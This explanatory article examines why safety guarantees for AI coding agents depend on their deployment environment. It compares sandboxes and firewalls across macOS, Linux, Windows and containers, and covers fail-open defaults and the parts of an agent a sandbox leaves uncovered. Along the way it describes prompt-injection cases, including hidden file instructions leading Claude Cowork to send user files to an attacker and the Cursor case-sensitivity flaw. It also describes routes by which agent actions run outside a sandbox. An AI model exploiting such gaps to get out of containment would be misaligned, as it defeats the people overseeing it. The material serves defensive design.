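# Safety guarantees that hold only in some deployment environments

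## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to depend on its environment?

A safety guarantee for an AI product is a claim that a particular harm will not occur while people use it. For example, a developer might claim that a coding assistant will not delete files outside its project, or that a chatbot will refuse to help build a weapon. Such claims rest partly on how developers trained the model and partly on the software around it. That software matters more now that companies sell agents, which are models that run programs, edit files and browse the web for a user. The deployment environment is everything that a model or agent runs on and with: operating system, installed packages, settings, network, chip and serving software. A protection that works in one deployment environment may be weaker or absent in another.

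Most of the protective software is a guardrail, a sandbox or a monitor. A guardrail checks a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block or change them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's Claude assistants, describes a guardrail in which a small, fast classifier (a model that only sorts text into categories) can inspect the text a tool returns before the main model reads it.

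In a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) limits what a program can read, write or connect to. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. A monitor records or reviews an agent's actions, either as they happen or afterwards. Administrators of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can retrieve logs of its actions afterwards, which Anthropic distinguishes from live monitoring.

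The serving stack is the software and hardware that turn a request into a model's answer. When someone sends a request to a hosted model, one program picks a machine to handle it, and another may group it with other people's requests so that the chip can process them together. The chip then does arithmetic on the model's stored numbers, which the operator may have rounded to save memory. Users see none of this, but it matters for safety because the same process produces the model's refusals.

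### The form of a conditional guarantee

A conditional guarantee is a claim that a safety property holds provided that stated assumptions about the environment are true. With P for the property and A1 to An for the assumptions, it reads:

If A1 and A2 and … and An, then P.

For a coding agent's sandbox, P might be "no command started by the agent writes outside the project folder". A1 would be that the sandbox supports the operating system, A2 that the machine has the packages the sandbox needs, A3 that the sandbox is on, and A4 that every command goes through it. If A2 is false on a laptop, the conditional statement is still true, but it no longer gives a reason to believe P about that laptop. P may still hold there, because the agent may never try to write outside the folder.

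Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the software that controls the turnstile cannot detect people entering. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can send signals that lock and unlock the barrier. The software therefore meets the zoo's requirement only if certain facts about the turnstile hold, such as the fact that nobody can push a locked barrier. If the lock wore out, the software would still send the right signals, but visitors could enter without paying. Jackson and Zave require designers to state explicitly every such fact they rely on.

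Even a mathematically proved safety guarantee can depend on its environment. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent must supply a proof before each tool call, and a gatekeeper program checks the proof before it lets the call run. The paper's theorem on safety in the world covers any sequence of requests, including hostile ones, but only under assumptions A1–A6. One assumption is that the system's records keep matching the world. Another is that the clauses of the contract are strong enough to imply the safety that the parties wanted. The gatekeeper cannot check either of these, so someone has to establish that they hold in the deployment.

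Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, also usually rely on conditional claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most commonly consist of conditional claims supported by empirical evidence. One of its example claims is that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. At most 10% of the studies tied the claims to monitoring of the system in operation, through which an operator would discover that a condition no longer held. Outside AI, *Digital Dependability Identities* (2021) describes safety certificates that include their conditions in machine-readable form.

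### What a test in one environment supports

Suppose a vendor has an agent attempt 500 forbidden writes on a Mac, and the sandbox blocks all of them. The result supports P on that Mac. It supports P on another machine only to the extent that the assumptions that held on the Mac also hold there. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, on a Mac and a separate program called bubblewrap on Linux, so 500 blocked writes on a Mac would not test the code that does the blocking on a Linux laptop.

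The result also doesn't show which facts about the Mac mattered. The system version, the network settings and the user's privileges all stayed constant during the test, so any of them could be an unstated assumption. To find out, someone has to know the design or vary the conditions one at a time. Outsiders often cannot know the design. In the blog post *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document sandboxing products thoroughly, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's article of the same name as an exception.

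Across many machines, the worth of a guarantee depends on how often its assumptions are true. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, gives a formula for this, from the study of computer systems that must survive faults:

Pr(P in the real system) = Pr(P given X) × Pr(X in the real system) + ε

The probability that a guaranteed property P holds is the probability that P holds when its assumptions are all true, multiplied by the probability that they are all true, plus a remainder ε. Testing or proof establishes the first factor, and Powell calls the second assumption coverage. If X stands for the assumptions taken together, ε can be read as the cases where P holds although X is false. If those cases get no credit, the probability that P holds can't exceed assumption coverage, so a perfect protection whose assumptions are true on 80% of machines counts as protecting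 only 80% of them. Coverage can fall quickly as assumptions are added. If a guarantee needs five assumptions, each true on 95% of machines and independent of the others, all five are true on only 77%.

A designer can raise coverage by assuming less, though this usually takes more resources. In Powell's example, a group of redundant computers that must survive the failure of one unit needs two units if the designer assumes that a failing unit simply stops, and four if the designer assumes nothing about how it fails.

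### Four ways a guarantee fails to carry over

The mechanism behind a safety guarantee may be missing in some environments. Claude Code's sandbox runs on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux system inside Windows), but on native Windows the agent runs its commands without a sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation. Switching to a different product can also remove the sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that some had no built-in sandbox.

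A mechanism can also be present but weaker in some environments. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox has an optional component that blocks a type of local connection between programs. Two Linux laptops can both have a working sandbox while only one blocks those connections, and checking only whether the sandbox is on won't show the difference.

Other protections work fully but cover less than the user thinks. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, restricts shell commands, the typed instructions through which the agent runs other programs. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and several kinds of helper program run with the user's full access. Anthropic documents all of this, but many users will not have read the documentation, and someone who sees only the word "sandbox" is likely to assume that it contains the whole agent.

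The fourth possibility is that the guardrail, sandbox and monitor stay the same but the model behind them behaves differently. Anthropic's release notes for 11 March 2026 describe such a fault on three cloud platforms, Bedrock, Vertex and Microsoft Foundry, where Claude Code silently gave some subagents older versions of the model the user had requested. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Those results apply only to the model tested, so nobody can assume the same rates for an older version.

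Firms that build on another company's model face this problem continually. As Lee and colleagues point out, the model may change outside the firm's control, so the firm cannot freeze the configuration that its safety case describes. The safety case may also no longer apply after a change in the serving stack, even if the model's name stays the same.

These failures need different checks. An inventory of machines will show where a mechanism is missing, and a careful reading of the documentation will usually show what a mechanism covers. Repeating the tests in the new environment may be the only way to detect a weaker mechanism or a different model.

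### Fail open, fail closed and silent weakening

When software cannot start one of its protections, it can fail open, which means carrying on without the protection, or fail closed, which means stopping. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, classes failing open as a flaw but explains that designers want to keep the product working to hold down administration and support costs. It warns that failing open, at the least, gives administrators a false sense of security. Among coding agents, Claude Code fails open by default, running commands unsandboxed when its sandbox cannot start, whereas Devin's command-line agent fails closed, refusing to run if the user or the company has asked for a sandbox it cannot provide.

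Silent weakening is a loss of protection that produces no error or warning that the responsible person would see. A tool can fail open with a notice on the screen, or silently. Claude Code used to fail open silently when the user had switched the sandbox on but the machine lacked the required packages. The agent then ran without the sandbox. Anthropic fixed this on 17 March 2026 by adding a visible warning at startup.

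Whether a startup warning is enough to prevent silent weakening depends on who is responsible. The developer at the keyboard sees the warning, but the security manager who set the company-wide policy may never see it and so may not know that the guarantee has weakened. A guarantee can also weaken silently when nothing has failed. The subagents that ran on older models, for example, still did their work and returned answers.

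### An invented example: 1,000 laptops

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company has 1,000 employees with one laptop each. It buys a coding agent and turns on the agent's sandbox for everyone by policy. The sandbox supports macOS and Linux, needs one extra package on Linux, and does not support native Windows.

| Laptops | Number | Can the sandbox run? | If the tool fails open | If the tool fails closed |
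|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 600 | Yes | Protected | Protected |
| Linux with the package | 210 | Yes | Protected | Protected |
| Linux without the package | 40 | No | Agent runs unprotected | Agent does not start |
| Native Windows | 150 | No | Agent runs unprotected | Agent does not start |

If the tool fails open, everyone can use it, but only 810 machines (81%) are sandboxed. The management console still shows the policy as applied on 100% of machines, because it records the setting rather than whether the sandbox is running. If the tool fails closed, no agent runs without a sandbox, but 190 people cannot use the tool.

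Powell's formula shows where the company should spend its effort. If the sandbox stops 99% of forbidden writes where it runs, and nothing stops them elsewhere, the figure for the whole company is 0.99 × 0.81, or about 80%. Improving the sandbox from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point, while installing the missing package on 40 Linux laptops would add about four. The average also doesn't show which departments are unprotected. If the finance department works entirely on Windows, it has no protection at all.

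A vendor that sells mainly to individual developers has good reason to make its tool fail open. A tool that won't start on the first day looks broken, and each failed start leads to a support request or a lost customer. A vendor that sells to security departments has the opposite incentive, since those customers are paying for a boundary they can rely on.

Both defaults have drawbacks that the table does not show. Companies often relax other oversight once they have a sandbox, which is part of the sandbox's purpose. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. If the invented company stopped reviewing the agent's commands by hand because the policy read 100%, the 190 unprotected machines would lose that review too. If the sandbox failed closed, the company would learn about the 190 machines on the first morning, but it would also face pressure to drop the requirement.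 According to Devin's documentation, if administrators make the sandbox compulsory, Windows users cannot run the tool until Windows support arrives or the administrators make the sandbox optional. If the invented company made it optional for everyone, protection would depend on which employees switched it on, and coverage could fall well below 81%.

### Ordinary bugs and attacks

Software has an ordinary bug when it fails to meet its specification in an environment that the specification covers. For example, until a fix on 17 March 2026, an add-on script in Claude Code could approve an action that a company's own rules forbade. Installing a patch fixes such a bug. The laptop example has nothing to patch, because the vendor never offered Windows support and every component works as the vendor describes.

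An attack can also succeed when a protection works as specified. Claude Cowork's sandbox allowed traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a malicious file could lead the agent to send a user's files to an attacker's account at that service. According to Anthropic, the sandbox worked perfectly. The mistake was in the choice of P, because "traffic goes only to approved addresses" is a weaker property than "the user's data stays with the user". Running the product on a different laptop would not have prevented the attack. Anthropic changed the rule so that requests to its service pass only if they carry the virtual machine's own credentials.

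A safety guarantee depended on its environment if the same software would have protected the user on another machine or under another setting. A failure of this kind can also involve a bug. Claude Code's fallback to unsandboxed commands is a documented design decision and remains the default, but the missing warning about it was a bug, which Anthropic listed as a security fix.

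## Why does the same sandbox protect differently on macOS, Linux and Windows?

Coding agents try to apply much the same rule on every desktop system. In OpenAI's Codex, a command may by default read almost any file, write only inside the project folder, and use the internet only if the user allows it. OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex needs the operating system to enforce this rule. A command started by an agent is an ordinary program that reaches files and the network by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and only the kernel can reliably block them. macOS, Linux and Windows offer different ways to make the kernel block requests, so the rule needs three implementations, each with different assumptions about the machine.

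### macOS: rules attached to a program

On a Mac, the agent writes a Seatbelt profile, a text file of rules such as "refuse all writes except inside this folder". It then starts the command through a system program that attaches the profile. The kernel then checks the command's requests against the profile, and any program the command starts inherits the same restrictions. The agent can generate a new profile whenever the rules change.

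A Mac sandbox must restrict access to system services as well as files, because a confined command could otherwise ask a service to start another program outside the sandbox. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, commands run by the code editor's built-in agent can contact only the services that development tools need. Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages through which one Mac application controls another. Users can lift this block to make certain tools work, but Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox.

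### Linux: a private view of the machine

Linux can give a program its own view of the files or the network, which it calls a namespace. The tool bubblewrap uses namespaces to build a sandbox in four steps:

1. It creates a new, empty file tree that only the command will see.
2. It attaches the computer's disk to that tree as read-only.
3. It attaches the project folder on top, as writable.
4. It starts the command inside the tree, with or without a network.

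A write outside the project then fails, just as it would on a read-only disk.

Two other kernel features, seccomp and Landlock, fill gaps. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. It can't filter by file name, but it can block a whole type of request, such as opening a local connection to another program. Landlock lets a program give up its own access to files outside a chosen set of folders, and it doesn't need namespaces. How much it can restrict depends on the kernel version. *cplt*, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, needs Linux 5.13 for Landlock and 6.7 for full network filtering.

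On Linux, Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp and keeps Landlock for machines where that combination does not work. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the strongest enforcement depends on kernel support and on whether ordinary users may create namespaces. The rules on namespaces differ even between versions of Ubuntu. Zed explains that Ubuntu began restricting namespaces in version 23.10 because attackers had exploited them, and that versions from 25.04 ship with an exception for bubblewrap. On the versions in between, users may have to add the exception themselves.

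The Linux method also has trouble protecting files that don't exist yet. A Seatbelt rule can name a file before it exists, but bubblewrap arranges the file tree only once, when the sandbox starts. Git, a version-control program, keeps its settings in hidden metadata files. Those settings can make Git run other programs later, outside the sandbox, so Zed normally stops its agent from writing to these files. But Zed warns that on Linux, an agent with access to a folder that isn't yet a Git repository could create them there. Claude Code handles this problem by placing empty, read-only files at protected locations while a command runs.

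### Windows: identities and permissions

Windows decides most file access by identity. Every running program has a token that records the user and groups it acts for, and every file has an access-control list that records what each identity may do with it. A sandbox therefore has to change the token, the lists or the user the program runs as.

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users either approved nearly every command or gave the agent full access. The team considered three existing Windows tools and rejected all of them:

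- **AppContainer** isolates applications strongly, but it suits applications that know in advance what they need. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else a task requires.
- **Windows Sandbox** is a disposable virtual machine. Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's real tools, and Windows Home does not include the feature.
- **Integrity levels** stop less trusted programs from writing to more trusted files. To let Codex write to a project, the team would have had to mark the whole project as low-trust, which would have opened it to every other low-trust program on the computer.

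The team then built a prototype that needed no administrator rights. Windows calls the use of such rights elevation, so Wiesen calls this version the unelevated sandbox. It created an artificial identity named sandbox-write and gave that identity permission to write in the project folder, apart from a few protected subfolders such as the Git metadata. Codex then ran each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows apply this test:

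Write allowed = (the user may write) AND (at least one identity on the restricted list may write)

The restricted list contained Everyone (a built-in Windows group), the current login session and sandbox-write. A typical private document granted write permission to its owner but to none of these three, so Windows blocked the write. In the project folder, sandbox-write had permission, so the write succeeded.

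If a folder lets Everyone write, both conditions are true there, and the sandbox cannot stop the command from writing to it. OpenAI's *Sandboxing*, which describes an experimental version, lists this as the main limitation and says that Codex scans for such folders and recommends tightening their permissions. The later redesign keeps Everyone on the list, and OpenAI's *Windows* still states that the sandbox cannot fully protect these folders. Protection can therefore differ between two laptops with the same version of Windows and Codex if an installer on one of them made a folder writable by Everyone.

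The prototype's network limits were weaker still. Windows Firewall generally needs administrator rights, so Codex changed settings that many programs read when they start, directing their traffic to an address where nothing answers. It also put dummy versions of some network tools where programs would find them before the real ones. Wiesen calls these limits "advisory". Hostile code could ignore them, and so could harmless programs with their own networking code.

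### The elevated redesign

To block the network properly, the team needed a firewall rule that covered only the agent's commands. Windows Firewall can match a user, a program file or a network address, but not an artificial identity on a restricted token. A rule for the developer's account would also have blocked the developer's own network access, and a rule for Python would have blocked every Python program on the machine.

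The team therefore gave the agent its own user accounts. During setup, Codex creates CodexSandboxOffline, whose outgoing traffic the firewall blocks, and CodexSandboxOnline, which the firewall rule doesn't affect. Commands run as one of these users, still under a write-restricted token. This complicated other parts of the product. The new accounts can't read the developer's personal folder by default, so setup has to grant them access to a list of common folders, a step Wiesen calls best-effort. Codex also needs a separate helper program to start commands under the new accounts.

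The unelevated version remains as a fallback because the redesign needs an administrator's approval. Setup fails if someone declines the prompt, or if company policy forbids new local accounts, firewall changes or the type of login that the sandbox users need. OpenAI notes that some managed company laptops block these steps. A strict security policy can therefore leave a company's developers with weaker network protection than a developer who has full control of a personal laptop. An administrator has to check the sandbox's mode to find out which protection applies.

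### The same setting with different effects

Claude Code restricts network access differently on Linux and WSL2 than on macOS, with nearly the same result. On Linux and WSL2, each sandboxed command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. A relay carries the command's traffic to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against the user's list of approved sites. On macOS, the command shares the computer's normal network, and Seatbelt by default refuses any connection except the one to the proxy. Downloading a package from an approved site works on either system, but the systems differ in less common uses. The table also includes examples from Zed and Codex.

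| Product and action | macOS | Linux | Windows, through WSL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: turn on access to servers on the same computer | Opens every local port | No effect | No effect |
| Claude Code: use Git over SSH (an encrypted login protocol) with an approved host | Fails | Works | Works |
| Zed: approve one website | Allows that site | Allows that site | Not available; the agent must ask for the whole network |
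| Codex: hide files whose names match a pattern | Needs no scan | Hides files that a scan finds before the sandbox starts | Same as Linux |

The last row matters to anyone who uses a pattern to hide passwords. Codex users can limit how many folder levels the scan covers. A matching file below that limit would presumably stay readable on Linux because the scan would miss it, but the same configuration hides it on a Mac.

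The failures in the table also affect safety, because people may respond by running the affected tools outside the sandbox. For Git over SSH on a Mac, Anthropic recommends switching to a web connection. If that isn't possible, it suggests running Git's network commands outside the sandbox, where they can reach any host. Some other command-line tools, including GitHub's, may fail to verify secure connections under Seatbelt, and Anthropic suggests running those outside the sandbox too. Tools exempted this way have the user's full access. A Mac user may therefore need more exceptions than a Linux user doing the same work.

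Unlike ordinary Linux, WSL2 lets Linux programs start Windows programs by passing requests to Windows over a local connection. Claude Code needs its optional seccomp filter to block that connection. Without the filter, a sandboxed command can start a Windows program that runs outside the Linux sandbox.

Credential masking differs more visibly. Suppose a developer wants the agent's commands to log in to GitHub without seeing the token stored in a file. On Linux and WSL2, Claude Code gives the command a copy of the file with a placeholder in place of the token, and the proxy inserts the real token into requests to approved sites. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead. The command can't read the real token in either case, but on a Mac any tool that logs in with that file stops working inside the sandbox.

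Claude Code's sandbox protects better against one user mistake on macOS than on Linux. Users can supply a pattern that marks which part of a file is secret. If a typing error makes the pattern match nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file unmasked on Linux, so commands can read the real token. On macOS, with file isolation on, it blocks the file before trying the pattern, so the error doesn't expose the token.

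### One interface over three systems

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which partly address these differences. A developer describes the limits once, and MXC translates them for the operating system. GitHub uses MXC for local sandboxes in its Copilot coding assistant, and GitHub (2026) promised "a consistent isolation experience" on macOS, Linux and Windows.

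The limits are described the same way on every system, but Seatbelt enforces them on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux, and a mechanism related to AppContainer on Windows. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of online notes on the project, reports that the macOS version rejects rules for individual sites or addresses because Seatbelt can't express them. Anthropic's sandbox works around this limitation with its proxy.

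Enforcement can also vary between Windows machines. Holmwood (2026) read the source code for *MXC Internals* and found three levels of protection on Windows. MXC uses the strongest one the machine supports. At the strongest level, Windows receives the whole policy in one call and enforces it. At the weakest, MXC edits the permissions on the user's files and has to undo the changes afterwards. GitHub's local sandboxing now requires a recent version of Windows 11 that supports the strongest level (*Using local sandboxing*), which makes protection more uniform but excludes older machines.

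Microsoft warned in an early version of its project page that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It removed the warning on 6 October 2026, a day before the first stable release. According to the online notes, the enforcement mechanisms did not change when the warning was removed, and MXC should still be treated as protection against accidents rather than determined attackers.

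Codex added MXC as a sandbox option on Windows in September 2026. Codex normally stops a sandboxed command from connecting freely to other servers on the same computer, but MXC cannot enforce this restriction, according to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a summary of one developer's public code changes. When Codex manages the network under MXC, it allows these connections by default and rejects a configuration that explicitly forbids them, so the default on Windows depends on which sandbox is running.

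### When a file's name leads to a different file

Users approve access to files by path, so Zed's file guarantee requires the approved path to keep leading to the same object the sandbox opens. On Linux that object is an inode, the file system's record of a file or folder, and a path can lead to different inodes at different times. For example, an agent allowed to write in a folder could replace a subfolder with a link to a private location. If the sandbox then granted access to the subfolder by path, it would give the agent access to the private location.

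Zed prevents this by pinning the inode. It checks that the path contains no links, opens it, and keeps the file descriptor, a handle that identifies the inode directly. If the name is replaced afterwards, the handle still refers to the same inode.

On Windows, Zed's sandbox runs only inside WSL, where pinning works for files in the Linux file system. But WSL also gives Linux programs access to the Windows drive, through a mechanism similar to a network drive. Zed can pin the Linux inode for a Windows file, but this does not pin the Windows file itself. If the link between them changed while the sandbox was running, a command might write outside the approved area. The problem affects any project stored on the Windows drive, where many Windows users keep their work.

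Zed's developers tried to exploit the weakness and could not. When they used the standard attack of renaming part of a path, the inode number changed and Zed's check blocked access. WSL derives that number from Windows's own reference to the file, and that reference is about as stable as a Linux inode. However, the developers found no documented guarantee that this behaviour holds in every version and configuration of Windows and WSL.

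Zed designed its sandbox to withstand a motivated attacker who controls the project's files, but says it "cannot give the same guarantees" for Windows drives. It warns users in these cases and advises them to keep the sandbox on, since it still protects them far more than having no sandbox. It is sensible to treat a clean result from a limited set of machines the same way, as useful evidence that comes with a warning about where it may not hold.

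### File names that differ only in capital letters

Capital letters can cause a similar mismatch. Linux file systems normally treat Notes.txt and notes.txt as two files, while macOS and Windows treat them as one by default. A check that distinguishes capital from lowercase letters is therefore right on most Linux machines but wrong on most Mac and Windows machines.

The AI code editor Cursor had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-59944). Cursor protected certain configuration files from changes by its agent, but its check was case-sensitive. On a file system that ignores case, an attacker could hide instructions in something the agent read and get it to change a protected file by capitalising the file's name differently. Some of these files affect which programs Cursor runs, so the attacker could then run code on the user's computer. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.7.

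Git had the same problem in 2014 (CVE-2014-9390). Git blocks downloaded projects from writing to its metadata folder, but its check missed alternative spellings that macOS and Windows treat as the same name. A malicious project could use one to replace Git's settings and run commands. Linux users with ordinary file systems were not at risk. Git's maintainers released a fix that December. Developers who ran their automated tests only on Linux would have missed both flaws, because the checks worked there.

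### Which attacks the guarantee covers

A guarantee also depends on its threat model, the set of attackers and failures it is meant to withstand. Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the security firm Armadin published a way around the Windows version's restrictions in July 2026, but that Anthropic had replied in March that this was not a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host computer.

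Anthropic's reply fits its stated purpose for the virtual machine, which is to limit the damage a misbehaving or compromised Claude could do to the folder the user shared. Armadin's attack starts outside the virtual machine rather than with Claude. The agent's code is therefore guaranteed to stay within its limits only if no attacker is already running code on the host. A company that worries mainly about what the agent might do can accept that condition, but one that also worries about intruders on its laptops has reason to care about Armadin's finding, since the virtual machine gives an intruder another place to run code.

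The unelevated Codex sandbox's network limits keep ordinary tools off the network if they follow the settings they receive, but Wiesen acknowledges that he did not design the limits to withstand hostile code. They may be adequate against an agent that downloads something by mistake, but they give little protection against one following an attacker's instructions.

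## What happens when a protection cannot start or covers only part of the system?

Every sandbox for a coding agent needs something from the machine, such as a package, a kernel feature or a permission. Vendors differ in what their agents do when one of these is missing.

### When the sandbox cannot start

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If someone turns it on but it can't start, because a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported (native Windows, for example), Claude Code runs without it. Anthropic's *Settings reference*, as of late November 2026, includes a setting called failIfUnavailable, also off by default, that makes Claude Code exit with an error at startup instead.

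Anthropic added the warning in March 2026 and still documented it in May, but its current pages on the sandbox don't mention it. The product may still show the warning, but an administrator who reads only the documentation can't assume that it does.

When the sandbox fails, Claude Code may still require a person to approve commands, depending on its permission mode. Users can let sandboxed commands skip approval, but a command that can't run in the sandbox goes through the normal approval process. Developers who normally approve actions by hand will therefore see more prompts when the sandbox fails. If they have turned prompts off, almost nothing replaces the sandbox.

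Turning on failIfUnavailable closes most of this gap. If the sandbox passes the startup check but then fails to initialise, the session continues and Claude Code refuses each command that should have run in the sandbox. Sessions on Anthropic's servers are the exception. They can start anyway, with a warning, and do not enforce the user's file and network rules for the sandbox. They run in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, so they still have a boundary, but a rule that hides a particular file from commands would not apply.

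According to Zed's August 2026 documentation, the editor may run a command on Linux without a sandbox if bubblewrap, the program that creates the sandbox, is missing or fails to create one. The warning appears in the command's output, so a developer who reads only the agent's final answer could miss it. A machine with bubblewrap installed can still have no working sandbox, because Zed rejects any copy that runs with administrator rights. It does this because the model can influence the instructions that bubblewrap receives.

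According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the editor's Linux sandbox needs kernel 6.2 or later and permission to create namespaces, and without both, the editor asks for approval before it runs commands. This keeps the tool usable, but the approval step works only if someone is there to answer and reads what they approve.

Users can't always tell which of these behaviours they are getting. In a 2026 Cursor forum thread titled *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, a Mac user reported seeing that message in the command-line agent but no warning in the editor. The user could not tell whether the editor's sandbox was working or the editor was falling back to allowlist mode without a warning.

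Guardrails can fail to run too. Codex can send approval requests to a second agent for review, and if the review fails or times out, Codex does not carry out the action. Developers who build on Claude Code can attach hooks, which are their own code that runs at set moments, such as before a tool call. On 3 November 2026 Anthropic added an option that makes one type of hook block the action if the hook fails; without that option, the action goes ahead.

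### Ubuntu's restriction on namespaces

On versions of Ubuntu that restrict namespaces, installing bubblewrap may not be enough to start the sandbox. Anthropic tells users of Ubuntu 24.04 and later to check a kernel setting and, if the restriction is active, to add a profile for AppArmor, the Ubuntu component that enforces it. The profile exempts bubblewrap from the restriction, but commands inside the sandbox are still subject to it.

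OpenAI includes a substitute in Codex for machines without bubblewrap, but the substitute needs namespaces as well. Codex shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing or if the substitute can't create a namespace.

Cursor's desktop package installs the AppArmor profile automatically, but its command-line agent and remote environments do not. A developer whose sandbox works on an Ubuntu laptop may therefore find that Cursor's agent can't create one on a server.

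### Sandboxes inside containers

Many developers run agents in Docker or similar containers, which have their own files but share the host's kernel. In a container without special privileges, bubblewrap can't mount a fresh copy of /proc, the folder where Linux provides information about running programs. Claude Code's sandboxed commands then fail with an error.

Anthropic offers a setting for this case, enableWeakerNestedSandbox, which reuses the container's existing /proc. Sandboxed commands can then see information about other programs that a fresh /proc would hide. Anthropic warns that the option "considerably weakens security" and advises using it only where something else already provides isolation.

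Not every container protects against a command that gets past the weakened sandbox. If a developer has shared a home folder with the container and left its network open, such a command can read private files and send them anywhere. Anthropic recommends reviewing which shared folders the container can write to, which credentials a program inside could reach, and where it can connect.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends that if a container blocks Codex's sandbox, the developer should configure the container to provide the isolation and run Codex with its own sandbox off. A malicious project could steal anything inside the container, including Codex's login credentials, so OpenAI limits this advice to projects the developer trusts. Its example container has a firewall that allows only approved addresses, and includes bubblewrap so that Codex can still use its own sandbox if the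 container permits it.

Under either arrangement, the guarantee depends heavily on the container's configuration, which the agent's vendor usually has neither written nor tested. Two developers can run the same version of the same agent "in a container" with very different limits on the damage it could do.

### When a protection leaves out part of the agent

A sandbox or firewall can also start normally and still cover only some of what the agent does.

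| Protection | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | The agent's file and web tools, MCP servers, hooks |
| GitHub Copilot's agent firewall | Programs that the agent starts through its Bash tool, inside GitHub Actions | MCP servers, setup steps, anything outside GitHub Actions |
| Zed's sandbox | The terminal and web-fetching tools of Zed's own agent | Other agents in the editor, language servers, the user's normal terminal |

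MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools, such as access to a database. Claude Code runs some helper programs, including local MCP servers and many hooks, with the user's full access. A company could therefore have the sandbox running on every laptop while an MCP server reads and writes files that sandboxed commands can't access.

Coverage also depends on which setting an administrator uses. If the administrator adds a password file to the sandbox's list of unreadable files, shell commands can no longer read it, but the agent's own Read tool still can. A permission rule that forbids the Read tool from opening the file blocks both, because Claude Code also applies that rule to the sandbox. Network rules have the same asymmetry, so the sandbox's list of approved sites doesn't limit the agent's web-fetching tool.

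Even shell commands can run outside the sandbox, because by default the agent may retry a command there if it fails inside. In an interactive session, the permission mode determines whether a person, a classifier or nobody checks the retry. A rule that approves a command in advance also approves its unsandboxed retry, so a developer who approved a download tool to avoid repeated prompts may have allowed it to run with full access.

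Other commands run outside the sandbox because they don't work inside it. Docker is one example, and Anthropic suggests exempting the specific Docker commands that a project needs. Some of these commands read instructions from a file in the project folder that the agent can edit. The agent could therefore write instructions from inside the sandbox that Docker would run outside it.

A similar gap arises when an agent writes harmful code that runs outside the sandbox after the agent's command has finished. The sandbox can enforce every rule and still not prevent this. For example, Zed's sandbox lets the agent edit a project's build file, which the developer may later run in an ordinary terminal with full access. Zed also warns that the editor can run such code by itself. In projects written in the programming language Rust, the agent can add a component that a language server (a helper program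 that analyses code) executes automatically, outside the sandbox.

Anthropic considers Claude Code's built-in sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work, because it confines only shell commands. One remedy is to put the whole agent inside a single boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic also publishes the sandbox as a separate program, the sandbox runtime, which can wrap all of Claude Code, including its hooks and local MCP servers. If the runtime's default settings file doesn't exist, the runtime starts with the network blocked and allows writing only to a few of its own folders. If the file is invalid, the runtime doesn't start.

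### GitHub Copilot's firewall

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent does programming tasks in the background on machines run through GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. A firewall, on by default, limits which internet addresses the agent can reach, mainly to reduce the risk that it leaks code or secrets.

GitHub documents the firewall's gaps and advises customers not to treat it as a comprehensive security solution. It also says sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall even where it applies. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning appears on the pull request, the page where people review the agent's changes. Traffic from an MCP server does not go through the firewall, so it produces no warning. A reviewer who sees no warning can't tell whether the agent made no forbidden connections or made them by a route the firewall doesn't cover.

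The firewall also depends on the operating system. The agent runs on Linux by default, but since February 2026 customers have been able to switch it to Windows. GitHub's *Use Copilot coding agent with Windows projects* (2026) states that the firewall is incompatible with Windows and recommends using Windows only on machines where customers can set up their own network controls. A team that switches to Windows to run its tests, which takes a one-line change to a setup file, could therefore lose the firewall unintentionally.

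### Older examples from Kubernetes, systemd and Landlock

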